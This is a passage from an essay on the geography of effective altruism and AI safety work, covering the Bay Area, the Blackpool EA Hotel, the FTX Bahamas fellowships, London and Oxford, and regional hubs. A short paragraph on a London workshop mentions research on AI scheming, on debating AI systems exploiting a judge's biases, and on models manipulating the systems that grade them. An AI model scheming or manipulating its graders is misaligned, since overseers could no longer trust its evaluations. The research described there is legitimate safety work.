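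A member in Washington agreed with the conclusion but thought these reasons were poor. If saving money mattered so much, they argued, people should move to the countryside, and most people don't fly often enough to choose a city by its flights. Their own reason was that the Bay Area's culture put people out of touch with the world's actual problems. They preferred cosmopolitan cities such as New York, London and Singapore, where people meet others who disagree with them.

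The argument about universities has a similar weakness, since graduates don't have to stay where they studied. New York's EA organiser replied that students are easier to recruit when they can meet professionals who might mentor or employ them, which is a good reason to have some members near every large university.

An organiser in the Boston area had two stronger objections. The first was that new projects would lose the benefit of being near funders, and moving would take the funders weeks or months of work. The second was that Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for people to meet every week, so they don't form one hub.

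For people who prioritized AI, being near the leading AI companies mattered more than any of this. One EA called the case for keeping the main hub near those companies "totally ironclad", while preparing to move to Colorado because they couldn't see a good life for themselves in the expensive Bay Area.

Starting new projects elsewhere doesn't require anyone to uproot, but newcomers still have reason to go where there are more colleagues. In the example, a newcomer has to move whichever city they choose, so the difficulty of moving doesn't affect the choice. City A offers 100 colleagues and city B offers 20 units of better living, so the newcomer chooses A unless at least 81 others are going to B. But if only 15 people in A do work relevant to a specialist, B is better for that specialist even as the first to arrive. This may be why Washington has attracted policy organisations without anyone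 persuading the Berkeley community to move.

Nobody had the authority to adopt the proposal, and the EA Survey shows no clear shift away from the Bay Area since. Between 2022 and 2024, the Bay Area's share of respondents fell by half a percentage point, while New York's fell by more than a point and Washington's didn't change.

### The pull of the AI boom

San Francisco now has over 40% of all open AI jobs in the United States, according to *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (Hong, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about a million square feet of offices there in two years. A far larger share of the jobs that people in AI safety want, or want to influence, is in the city now than in 2020, when the Bay Area's rationalists could work from anywhere and many had already left.

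*most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* describes a growing push for EAs to move to the Bay Area. Several people had urged the writer to go, mostly to work on AI safety, but the idea had also caught on in animal welfare, a field the 2022 proposal had counted as a strength of New York. The writer was unconvinced, since people with cheap housing can afford to take risks, such as starting an organisation.

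The boom has also strengthened the case for leaving. Hong puts the average asking rent in the San Francisco area at $4,600 a month, over $1,000 more than a year earlier. That is more than half of the $8,400 a month an Astra fellow receives before tax, so most fellows presumably share housing. Staff with equity in AI companies can afford such rents far more easily than staff at small nonprofits.

High rents alone won't break up the Bay Area community. If B's advantage in the example rose from 20 units to 50, a person would still need at least 30 others to move with them. Making A cheaper doesn't require people to coordinate, and an improvement of 10 units would benefit everyone as much as a perfectly coordinated move. In the earlier debates, some EAs argued for making the Bay Area cheaper, and Open Philanthropy funded campaigns for more housing. In December 2025 San Francisco changed its rules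 to allow denser building in more of the city, but new homes take years to build.

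## Two hubs created from nothing: Blackpool and the Bahamas

A patron can start a community in a place nobody wants to move to first by paying people to come. In the example of a hundred people, the patron would have to offer 89 units to the first person to leave city A to make up for the loss. Someone who knows nobody in the field and can't afford A needs no payment, because city B's advantages outweigh the cost of moving. It therefore costs a patron less to start a hub with people on the edge of the community than with people who are already established.

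Cryptocurrency money paid for two attempts to create a hub. In 2018 Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who had made some successful investments, opened a hotel for EAs in Blackpool, a faded seaside resort in north-west England. In late 2021 the exchange FTX began inviting EAs to the Bahamas, where it had its headquarters.

### A cheap hotel by the sea

Colbourn paid £130,000 for the Blackpool building known as the EA Hotel, which had 17 bedrooms, a dining room, a lounge and a bar. According to the hotel's first fundraiser, the price was low because Blackpool had lost its visitors when foreign holidays became cheap, and many of its hotels stood empty because they never got permission to become ordinary homes.

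Guests could stay free for up to two years while they studied, did research or started a project. They got a room, vegan meals, cleaning and about £30 a week. In return, Colbourn asked them to pledge to work towards doing the most good they could. He wanted to spare people the usual long grant applications, and thought he could do this fairly only because few people would want to live in Blackpool. He expected too much demand in London or the Bay Area.

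The managers accepted anyone above a minimum standard, which they raised when rooms were scarce. They met each guest once a week to discuss progress instead of checking people thoroughly beforehand. By January 2019 every room was taken.

The hotel is now a charity called the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), and its admissions are more formal. CEEALAR reviews each applicant's project and how well it fits the charity's aims, which now centre on existential risk. It asks for no credentials and tells applicants it doesn't care about their "EA Forum karma", the points members earn when others like their posts. Successful applicants pay between nothing and £900 a month, depending on their means, and a few also get money for other living costs. They can stay for up to six weeks at first and extend to a year. People who can pay their own way may stay as "patrons" from £30 a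 night, which helps subsidise everyone else.

CEEALAR looks for grantees who couldn't otherwise enter the field because they lack money, contacts, credentials or a suitable place to work. Lightcone's office in Berkeley used nearly the opposite criteria, since a large grant or a widely read paper helped people get in.

### What a place costs

In early 2019 the hotel cost about £10,000 a month for 20 people, or £6,000 a year each. About a third of Colbourn's original budget was for staff. He calculated that people sharing an ordinary house in Blackpool could live on about £3,500 a year if they did their own cooking and cleaning.

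Costs have since risen much faster than British prices. The 2026 budget in CEEALAR's November 2025 appeal was £270,000, or £13,500 for each of about 20 places. The appeal also listed a funding gap of £330,000, or about 90% of the budget, which implies a budget of about £367,000, or £18,000 a place. Some of this money was for new programmes and building work, so these figures include more than the cost of housing residents.

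Even so, the hotel is cheap. On the lower figure, a year of lodging, food and desk space in Blackpool costs about $18,000. Lightcone spent about $14,000 a year per regular user on desk space and food, and its users still had to pay rent in Berkeley.

In 2024 CEEALAR compared its cost of just under $1,000 per person a month with an average of $5,500 to support an independent EA researcher. The comparison overstates the saving for donors, since independent researchers may have more experience and their grants may have to cover tax, savings and a family home. When members debated the hotel in 2019, one pointed out that donors could instead pay people directly to live somewhere cheap. The hotel is worth its staff costs only if residents gain something from living together.

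### What the guests did there

By its own count, CEEALAR has helped start at least six organisations and more than 100 long-term projects. Its former guests include a data scientist who became a research engineer at Britain's AI Security Institute and a freelance video editor who now hosts an AI safety podcast in French. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, may be the strongest example. The organisers of its first British course met at the hotel, and one of them later helped found ML4Good as an organisation, with funding for 18 courses.

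Successes like these are hard to attribute to the hotel. When a donor asked about this in the comments on Colbourn's fundraising page, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, the operations manager replied that staff knew something about roughly 200 past guests. He said at least half still worked on EA causes, and he estimated that at least a third of those would have had no other way to start or continue. About ten were in what he called high-impact roles, such as engineering at DeepMind.

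His estimate implies that the hotel brought about 33 people into the field or kept them there. At £10,000 a month for five years, that cost about £18,000 per person. This is good value if the estimate is right, but the "third" is a guess by a staff member who was asking for money and who apologised for the lack of firm data.

The figures also depend on which former guests reply. CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* reports that 80% of the alumni who responded were working in EA. People who have left the movement have less reason to respond, so the operations manager's "at least half" is a safer estimate.

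The hotel hosted 66 grantees in 2025 by November. CEEALAR presented this as a 36% increase, but much of it was a recovery from a poor year, since the hotel had hosted 60 in 2023. CEEALAR also reported that residents were more than twice as productive as they would otherwise have been. Residents can't observe what they would have done elsewhere, and they may overstate the benefits of their stay to a host who has fed them for months.

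Jaime Sevilla spent a week there researching game theory and decided not to work independently on technical AI safety. The short visit let him find that out without signing a lease, which he would have needed to do if he had moved to Berkeley.

### Company without prestige

Residents mostly praised the freedom to work and each other's company. In testimonials that the EA Hotel published after 20 months, Derek Foster wrote that it gave him somewhere to stay when he had run out of money. Linda Linsefors reported studying for many more focused hours than before and getting a lot of emotional support from other residents. Another resident said the company helped stave off depression while he taught himself. These people agreed to appear in a fundraiser, so the testimonials probably leave out anyone who was miserable in Blackpool.

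The hotel also gave residents some of the information that people usually move to a hub to get. In CEEALAR's *Our Alumni*, a guest called Morgan describes winning a large grant that they heard about only because everyone else in the building was applying. Twenty people who read different things and ate dinner together could spread this kind of news without a funder living nearby.

A resident who had lived in several Bay Area group houses found he was happier in Blackpool on much less money. He thought people judge their standard of living by those around them, and nobody at the hotel was rich. This is one person's comparison, but it fits the idea that low stakes make a place easier to live in.

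Living on donations still put pressure on some people. One former resident burned out a couple of times and attributed this to pushing themselves too hard when someone else was paying. If they returned, they planned to pay the hotel's £10-a-day holiday rate so they could tell themselves they were technically on vacation.

Residents also live with the staff who decide whether they can stay. CEEALAR sees this as an advantage, because staff learn how someone thinks and handles setbacks, which an application can't show. But a resident who needs another three months may feel assessed even at dinner. A friend of the current director acknowledged that mixing home and work could cause trouble, but knew of no serious case at the hotel. The operations manager said that burnout had affected staff more than guests.

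Blackpool is three to four hours by train from London. The manager wrote that people often criticised it for being "Not-Oxbridge or Not-London", though he pointed out that guests from other continents were much closer to both than they had been at home. A Bay Area donor's biggest complaint was that it was too far away to visit. The hotel partly made up for this by hosting events, and one early resident went to three AI safety workshops there.

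David Moss, who helps run the EA Survey, lived in Blackpool for just over a year, largely because of the hotel, and preferred the town to London even ignoring the cost. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* ranked Blackpool just behind Oxford and Cambridge in EAs per resident, among cities with at least ten EAs. Blackpool has about 140,000 people, so one full hotel could account for that ranking.

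The hotel had little standing in the ranking. In the 2019 debate about its funding, a critic noted that most residents reported "self-study", which the critic said was traditionally called "unemployed". The critic also thought the hotel would attract people unusually bad at earning a living. Colbourn replied that outsiders underrated the residents. Both could be right, since people without a track record include future researchers and people who will never finish anything, and the hotel existed because nobody could easily tell them apart.

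### Always a few months from closing

The hotel's managers once hoped to fill their whole street with more than 300 people, which they thought would put Blackpool on a par with London and the Bay Area. In 2026 the hotel has 15 to 20 residents at a time, slightly fewer than it had in 2019.

CEEALAR has been short of money for much of its existence. In January 2019 it had enough to last until May. In late 2023 its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, declined to renew its support, which left CEEALAR with less than four months' funding. According to CEEALAR (2024), an AI safety fund made an emergency grant when little more than a month's funding remained, and the EA Infrastructure Fund then paid for another year.

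By November 2025 the hotel was again down to about four months of funding, and its nineteenth-century roof was at risk of collapse. CEEALAR asked for at least £30,000 for repairs. Its fundraising page had raised $3,226 towards a goal of $150,000. Colbourn had stepped down as director that year to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI. His successor planned to turn the hotel into what CEEALAR called a "widely recognized incubator". The hotel seems to have survived, since *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* invited volunteers to spend four days there in September 2026.

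CEEALAR's dependence on grants has changed what it offers. After the 2024 rescue, it directed its programme towards AI safety for the rest of that year, and for 2026 it planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people. One reader of the 2025 appeal objected that the field already had plenty of fellowships but lacked somewhere to work "without constantly performing for funders". CEEALAR promised to keep open-ended stays, but explained that funders find it easier to assess a fellowship with measured results than cheap housing for people who direct their own work. Funders' preferences therefore affect who goes to Blackpool and what they do there, even though no major funder lives in the town.

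### Six months in the Bahamas

FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) invited people who already had EA jobs or projects they could do from the Bahamas. It offered travel, up to six months' housing, a shared office and $10,000. The $10,000 would have covered the early cost of living at the Blackpool hotel for more than a year. One aim was to "kickstart an EA community in the Bahamas". Applications closed in mid-November 2021, and the first housing was due to be ready in January.

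One defender of the Bahamas as a hub cited easy travel to the United States, low taxes, beaches and a growing cryptocurrency industry, but admitted that the islands shared many of the Bay Area's faults, including expensive housing and crime. The main attraction for EAs was FTX and its money.

Several people publicly questioned the plan. One thought $10,000 was low for moving abroad for six months, and wondered whether FTX was well placed to judge EA projects when existing funds already did so. An organiser answered that FTX was paying the main costs and had meant the stipend to cover the rest comfortably. In the discussion of *FTX EA Fellowships*, Ian David Moss worried that newcomers and locals would hardly interact, as sometimes happens in university towns. Colbourn had considered a similar problem in Blackpool and thought occasional outside guests would keep the hotel from becoming too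 insular.

The money quickly overcame members' reluctance to move. By spring 2022, the EAs who published criteria for choosing hubs had noticed that many members were living in the Bahamas. They took this as evidence that EAs would move if the result justified it, but didn't think the islands would make a good permanent hub. Organisers held similar fellowships in Prague and Mexico City, and a member in Dubai offered to pay for another fellowship and live with the fellows.

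Fellows had reasons for caution like those of Nadia, the hypothetical researcher whose housemate advised her funder. FTX provided their home and office, and its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, could pay for their next project. But only testimony from fellows could show how many kept doubts about the company to themselves, or whether they were more careful than grantees who lived elsewhere.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than a year after the first fellows were due to arrive, and the Future Fund's team resigned. Five days after the filing, MIT Media Lab (2022) announced that it would not go ahead with a 2023–24 fellowship for which the Future Fund had promised tuition, a stipend and $25,000 a year in research costs. Those students would have been in Massachusetts, but their funding depended on FTX. Anyone still living in the Bahamas on FTX's support could lose their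 housing and office as well as their funding.

| | Blackpool | The Bahamas |
|---|---|---|
| Who could come | People without money, contacts or credentials | People already in EA jobs or projects |
| What they got | Room, food and workspace, with an allowance for some | Travel, housing, office and $10,000 |
| Longest stay | Two years at first, now one | Six months |
| Who paid | The founder, then a few grantmakers and small donors | FTX |
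| What happened | Still taking bookings for 2026, often short of money | Backer went bankrupt in November 2022 |

Blackpool also began with a single donor, Colbourn, who had enough money for the first year, and for a few more if his cryptocurrency kept at least a third of its value. But he bought the building outright and planned to give it to a charity, so when a donor left, the residents still had somewhere to live while the managers looked for another. He also kept the hotel cheap enough for other donors to take over, which would have been much harder with a community used to free flights and beachside housing.

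### Did starting afresh remove the competition?

Neither hub had an established hierarchy when it opened, but people's standing elsewhere still mattered in the Bahamas because they needed an EA job or project to apply. A new location therefore isn't enough to give outsiders an equal chance. The Bahamas programme probably increased competition for a funder's approval by putting the applicants and the money in the same place, but this is inferred from the structure of the offer rather than from any record of how people treated one another.

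Blackpool is a better test because the building stayed the same while other things changed. The hotel was least selective when it had spare rooms and a founder willing to pay for them. Admissions became more selective as it filled up, and measurable results mattered more as it came to depend on grantmakers. This suggests that spare capacity and low stakes had kept it open to almost anyone, and that its newness had little effect. Colbourn seems to have understood this. When the hotel was full in 2019, he wanted to buy the derelict hotel next door for about £50,000 so that he wouldn't have to turn more people away.

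Selection effects complicate this, because Colbourn also expected Blackpool to appeal to people who cared less about status. If he was right, the same residents might have been relaxed in Berkeley, and ambitious people might have started competing in Blackpool. In the discussion of the 2025 appeal, someone from MATS, which has become very selective, offered resources and accreditation for a similar programme at the hotel. If the programme went ahead, long-term residents could report whether they began to care more about who got in, which could help to separate the effect of the place from the effect of who chose to live there.

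## London and Oxford as a second centre

London and Oxford, about an hour apart by train, have many employers, some of which don't depend on EA funding. Outside the Bay Area, this is probably the easiest place for a technical researcher to fall out with one organisation and find comparable work at another. By contrast, residents of the Blackpool hotel depended on one charity for housing and workspace, and fellows in the Bahamas depended on one company.

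### Oxford's institute and how it ended

The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with enough money to pay a few people for three years, and it lasted nearly 19. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom tried to spare his staff the usual chores of academic life. They didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. They were among the first people to do experimental work on AI alignment. One of them, Jan Leike, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.

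The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Researchers whom EAs admired could therefore have little standing in the department that employed them.

In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute's host faculty at Oxford stopped it from hiring or raising funds, according to the institute's closing statement. Its staff coined a unit of bureaucracy called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid. Staff blamed the faculty, but a former colleague thought the institute had brought much of this on itself by being uncooperative. The head of its scholars' programme resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

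In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, because a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, then concluded in August that he wasn't a racist and that the apology was sincere. It closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the closure.

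The hiring freeze hurt the administrators most. Tanya Singh, who ran operations, sometimes worked 22-hour days before she left in June 2022. She was short of colleagues because the university wouldn't let her employer recruit them, a cause of exhaustion unlike any in Berkeley.

After the pandemic the institute had moved into Trajan House, an office it shared with CEA and similar nonprofits. In the summer of 2022, Ough writes, every other person there seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where FTX was based, so Oxford's academics were also exposed to FTX's money.

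CEA has run the building since August 2025, and *Trajan House current goals and updates* describes it as the main hub for CEA and Forethought, a research group. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Bostrom's institute, now has an office in London. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research centre close to EA, has also closed. Some of the academics remain, including Toby Ord, but Oxford has lost the two institutes that gave members university posts for this kind of work.

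### How London overtook it

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy published by GovAI, dates British worries about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012 and attributes them to progress at companies like DeepMind, which is based in London. But the government did little about such risks until 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November 2023 he announced the body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

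By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Based on the 2025 estimate, its staff would make up about a tenth of the field. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American equivalent's at $10 million.

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office in September 2023. In its launch announcement, LISA argued that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. London also had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. MATS already ran regular cohorts in London, partly because Britain's immigration rules were easier for its participants.

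By early 2025 the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) housed Apollo Research, the training organisation BlueDot Impact and half a dozen programmes in its Old Street office, along with individual researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities, according to one of its job advertisements. GovAI also brought in newcomers, taking 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025 and running cohorts in both London and Washington for the first time.

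The companies and the government had already brought people to London, so LISA's founders didn't create this hub the way Colbourn created Blackpool's. LISA gave people without a large employer a place to work. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000, and long-term residents pay towards the costs.

### Working for the state

In Berkeley, someone who dislikes nonprofits funded by Coefficient Giving can work for an AI company or leave the field. In London, they can also work for the government at the institute, whose staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A new researcher there may work with colleagues who have never heard of LessWrong and so don't judge anyone by their reputation on it.

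The institute also handles conflicts of interest more formally than a group house could. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic but sold his stake after joining. He said this was an expensive choice. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and when The New York Times interviewed him, it looked as though its value might soon reach $900 billion.

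The state-run institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and agencies, which presumably limits what its staff can discuss with friends at LISA. Its funding depends on ministers, who can change their minds, as the Oxford faculty did.

It pays staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. The pay is low compared with those companies, but it is less clear that London's nonprofits pay less than Berkeley's. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job notice for London, offers £100,000 to £200,000 (up to about $270,000). An Astra fellow in Berkeley gets the equivalent of about $101,000 a year.

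After ten days in the Bay Area, Hobbhahn (2022), who now runs Apollo, guessed that the same standard of living cost 1 to 1.5 times as much there as in London. If so, the institute's top ordinary salary is equivalent to $195,000 to $293,000 in the Bay Area. San Francisco's rents have risen sharply since his visit, so London's advantage may now be larger. He also thought money mattered more in the Bay Area than in Western Europe, because life was very easy for people who could afford services and much worse for those who couldn't.

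Government money reaches people outside the institute as well. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced 60 grants through its Alignment Project, whose backers had committed £27 million in total. The project gives researchers who have annoyed the field's largest funder a second place to apply. American companies are also paying for work in Britain. *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reported in October that the chipmaker Nvidia was putting $250 million into British AI safety research, and that the investment might deepen Britain's reliance on American technology.

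### A smaller scene in a bigger city

One visitor from the Bay Area was surprised to find so little of a rationalist community in London, even though plenty of people there must read LessWrong and the EA community seemed active. They wrote that in the Bay Area, anyone who shows up gets invited to something interesting every week. They thought the reason might be that Berkeley had a head start, that Britain had no organisation like Lightcone, or that the British were less weird, but they didn't know how much weight to give each.

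An old LessWrong thread, *PSA*, gives an idea of what London lacks. Berkeley had enough rationalists for a choir, for evenings of songs everyone knew, and for even a picky person to find friends and partners. The writer loved this but admitted it was easy to get stuck seeing only other rationalists. Someone in the thread named Berlin as Europe's hub, and another reader asked whether it really had more members than London.

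London's size probably matters as much as its culture. The main workplaces are close together. The institute is on Parliament Square, LISA is in Old Street and many technology companies are around King's Cross. LISA's founders reckoned that researchers and policymakers were all within 30 minutes of one another. But the city has about nine million people, and colleagues who live in Walthamstow and Brixton need most of an hour to visit each other. They will see each other at work or at events, and less often by chance at the weekend.

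That distance may be a relief for someone who can't stop thinking about AI. The reader who had worked in Boston, Oxford, Washington and Berkeley noticed only in Berkeley that colleagues filled nearly every party. But the distance is harder on a newcomer with no friends in the city, because London has fewer of the casual gatherings where they might make some. A quieter social life also doesn't by itself keep people's roles separate, as the British trustee's case showed.

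### Do the two hubs work on different problems?

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* claims that the British and Bay Area movements already have distinct identities and priorities, and that the resulting debate improves the work of both. It gives no examples or figures. If true, this would be a strong argument for a second centre, because members whose views are unpopular in one city might find them taken seriously in the other.

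The programme of a conference in March 2026 is a partial check. FAR.AI, a Berkeley organisation, brought more than 200 people together in London. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists 34 speakers, including eight from Google DeepMind, four from the AI Security Institute and two from the European Union's AI Office. None was listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. The speakers' employers differed from those a Berkeley audience might expect, but their subjects (interpretability, oversight, evaluations and governance) would have fitted a conference in Berkeley. The list also reflects who accepted an invitation.

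Some of the sharpest disagreement was among people based in Britain. Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, made much the same criticism of research on scheming as the paper *Lessons from a Chimp*. Hobbhahn, whose organisation specialises in research on scheming, wanted to work out which training conditions produce it. Another speaker from the institute had found that debate between AI systems, proposed as a way to help people supervise them, can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's biases. A DeepMind researcher reported that debate can make it harder for models to manipulate the systems that grade them.

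These examples suggest that employers influence what researchers work on more than cities do. A government institute studies cyberattacks and biological weapons because governments are responsible for defending against them. DeepMind moved away from some interpretability work, which set it apart from Anthropic, but the two companies would probably have differed even if they had been in the same city.

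Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. Both are in London, so he could change employers without moving to another city. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he was wrong to assume that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside an AI company. He thinks company safety teams keep to a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because some work is easiest to do there and partly because of "a dose of groupthink".

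Researchers could measure how places differ by adding authors' cities to a collection of papers like the one Roytburg and Miller sorted by vocabulary. They would need to compare employers of the same type, such as London nonprofits with Berkeley nonprofits, and include the preprints and forum posts that Roytburg and Miller left out.

### The manor house at Wytham

In April 2022 Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a 27-bedroom manor house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. It paid £14.9 million (Neate, 2024, *Abbey bought to be altruism retreat put on sale for £15m*). Open Philanthropy gave £17.3 million in all to buy, renovate and run the house, which critics called the "effective altruist castle".

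Wytham Abbey did some of what its supporters hoped. One researcher ran a private retreat there in 2023 for people from two fields that rarely met. In a comment on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, he said the retreat had attracted some of the best people from both fields and had been valuable for his own research. He thought the old building felt like an Oxford college, and compared the hall used for a recent EA conference in the Bay Area to a faceless bureaucracy.

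In 2024 Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the house. The employee who led its evaluation said in the same discussion that the house saved money for events that would otherwise have rented a venue, and made some events possible or better. After FTX collapsed and grants became scarcer, these benefits were worth less than the running costs, though by the standards of early 2022 they would comfortably have been worth it. The employee ranked bad publicity among the ten most important considerations but outside the top three, below practical matters such as the number of bathrooms.

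Habryka, who runs a venue in Berkeley, suspected that the real reason for the sale was reputation. He predicted that the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss. It sold in November 2025, about a year and a half after events stopped, and Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million. He was right about the loss, which was £8.95 million, or 60% of the purchase price, though keeping the house might not have been cheaper. The lost money would have paid for the Blackpool hotel's 2026 budget for 33 years.

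For ordinary members, the main effect was probably embarrassment. Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, regretted not objecting to the grant. He had considered the risk to his own organisation but overlooked the harm to many people who had nothing to do with the building. Someone running a student group in another country could have to defend the purchase of a manor house they would never visit. One commenter guessed that organisers whose funding had been cut resented the house, lost time and morale defending it, and in some cases drifted away from EA. The EA Survey can't separate any such effect from that of FTX's collapse a few months after the purchase.

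The purchase also shows that members who moved to Britain could still get American funding. Open Philanthropy received the plan while FTX was promising huge sums, which made spending on this scale look normal in Oxfordshire as well as in Berkeley.

### Moving between the two

When Hobbhahn visited the Bay Area in 2022, he loved the density of researchers and enjoyed talking with them over lunch. He had thought the knowledge he gathered online was up to date, and was surprised to learn that it lagged three to six months behind the actual research. He advised people elsewhere to visit from time to time, though he disliked giving advice that many couldn't afford to follow.

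The gap may have narrowed for Londoners since then, because more unpublished work now starts in London. British organisations still want a presence in California. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave hiring more top talent as one reason for opening there. Apollo Research announced a San Francisco office in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) and began hiring for every technical role in both cities. It also planned an office in Washington from June.

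People move between London and the Bay Area in both directions. Irving announced in 2026 that he would leave the AI Security Institute and return to the Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit doing alignment research. He was returning for family reasons, so his move is weak evidence of which hub is better for research. He called the institute his favourite job to date, had mixed feelings about leaving, and planned to stay on as an adviser. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's team for attacking AI safeguards, chose London over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard.

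### A second chance or a second circle?

LISA chooses its residents by their research ability, their agreement with its mission and their "cultural fit". It mostly wants humble, curious people who have a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference. It also charges for desks, as one user of the Lightcone Offices had recommended, and reduces the price for people who can't pay. But leaders of the organisations already there help decide who joins, and a criterion like cultural fit could exclude the awkward people Habryka regretted turning away.

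London has other AI safety offices and events besides LISA's. Arcadia Impact runs an office used mostly by people working alone, and its events are for students and young professionals new to AI safety. GovAI has also experimented with offering desks. Someone LISA turns down may still find company at these places, but might not hear the same lunchtime speakers.

A second centre helps a rejected person most if it judges them independently. Suppose an office in Berkeley turns away 100 researchers and all of them apply to an office in London that accepts 40% of applicants. The London office would accept 40 of them if it made every decision independently, but 20 if it followed the Berkeley office's decision half the time.

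Some of the same people and organisations assess researchers in both hubs. LISA asks for references from MATS mentors, many of whom work in the Bay Area, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI among the charity's six trustees. The funder that paid for LISA also supports much of the work in Berkeley. This overlap helps researchers with a good reputation in California, who can start work in London as soon as they arrive, but does little for those with a bad reputation, deserved or not.

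British members in the EA Survey aren't meaningfully more satisfied with EA than Americans are, so there is no sign there that a second centre has made the community as a whole happier. It may still matter a great deal to particular people. It gives a career to an Indian engineer who can't get an American visa, or to a researcher whose partner works in London. Thurio, the interviewee who softened his criticism of an old employer because he doubted he could find equally useful work outside EA, might speak more freely if a government institute would hire him.

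## Regional AI safety hubs: what they offer and whether they help

When LISA opened its shared office in London, the city had DeepMind and was about to get a government institute. Most cities have neither. AISafety.info's *Join a community* counts about 60 in-person AI safety communities worldwide, but they typically offer just a weekly meetup. A regional hub also rents an office where people in the field can work side by side.

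### Who a local office is for

Many AI safety employers require staff to live near an existing hub, or strongly prefer it. This makes it hard for someone like a 42-year-old security engineer in Denver to enter the field if she has a mortgage, two children at school and a partner with a good job. She would have to move her whole family, whereas a recent graduate can rent a room in Berkeley and go home if it doesn't work out.

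Advocates of regional hubs say that Denver, Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal have many technical workers but no hub. An office in one of these cities could introduce local engineers to people already in the field, and new organisations that started there might eventually offer local jobs. Founders who can't move would have peers who took their ideas seriously, and remote staff would have a better place to work than home. Advocates also hope that separate communities will think differently, though there is only weak evidence of this from London and the Bay Area.

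People outside rich countries face greater obstacles, because many lack the money to move or a passport that would let them stay. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a 2026 proposal by the founder of a hub in Lisbon, found only seven AI safety communities in Africa on a public map, fewer than in the Netherlands, and none in South Korea.

### Objections to opening more

Someone has to run the office, and a person who can start one from nothing could probably do other valuable work. To address this, the Lisbon founder proposes sending experienced founders to cities without a hub, for three to six months each. A local person would own the project from the start and draw a local salary, while the visitor would do most of the early work before moving to the next city. The founder accepts that employers in London or San Francisco may later hire the local organiser, in which case the plan depends on finding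 a successor.

A sceptical reader replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that it would be simpler to give more help to organisers already there. The Lisbon and Singapore hubs support both the proposal and this objection, since their founders were outsiders but each found local people to work with.

An office also needs members to be worth opening, but a city without an office has trouble attracting them. In *Launch New Zealand's First AI Safety Co-working Space*, Humphrey asked donors to pay the first year's lease on an office in Christchurch when two members had committed to paying NZ$500 a month each. She hoped memberships would cover the costs within nine months of opening. The hubs in Toronto and Singapore had an easier start because some of their first members already worked remotely for organisations elsewhere. Those members needed a desk and company, and their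 salaries didn't depend on the hub's success.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. The Sydney AI Safety Space expected to spend about $56,000 on its office in the year to July 2027, for more than 20 members who would use eight desks on an average day. That is under $2,800 per member, a fifth of what Lightcone spent per regular user in Berkeley, though Lightcone's figure included meals and staff.

The most serious objection to a new hub is that it may keep people away from an existing one where they would have achieved more. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* favours spreading AI work across more American regions, but acknowledges that many scholars, going back to the economist Alfred Marshall, have argued for concentrating innovation.

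How much an existing hub loses when a new one opens depends on how quickly extra colleagues stop being useful. Suppose an office in Denver has 20 members. Without it, three of them would have moved to a Bay Area community of 500, and the other 17 would have stayed in Denver and known nobody in the field. As in the earlier examples, each colleague in the same city is worth one unit.

With the office, each of the 20 people has 19 colleagues, for a total of 380 units. Without it, the three movers would each have had 502 colleagues, and each of the 500 people already in the Bay Area would have gained three, for a total of about 3,000 units. The office therefore causes a net loss of about 2,600 units. But if nobody benefits from more than 30 colleagues, the movers would have got only 90 units between them and the 500 would have gained nothing, so the office produces a net gain of 290 units.

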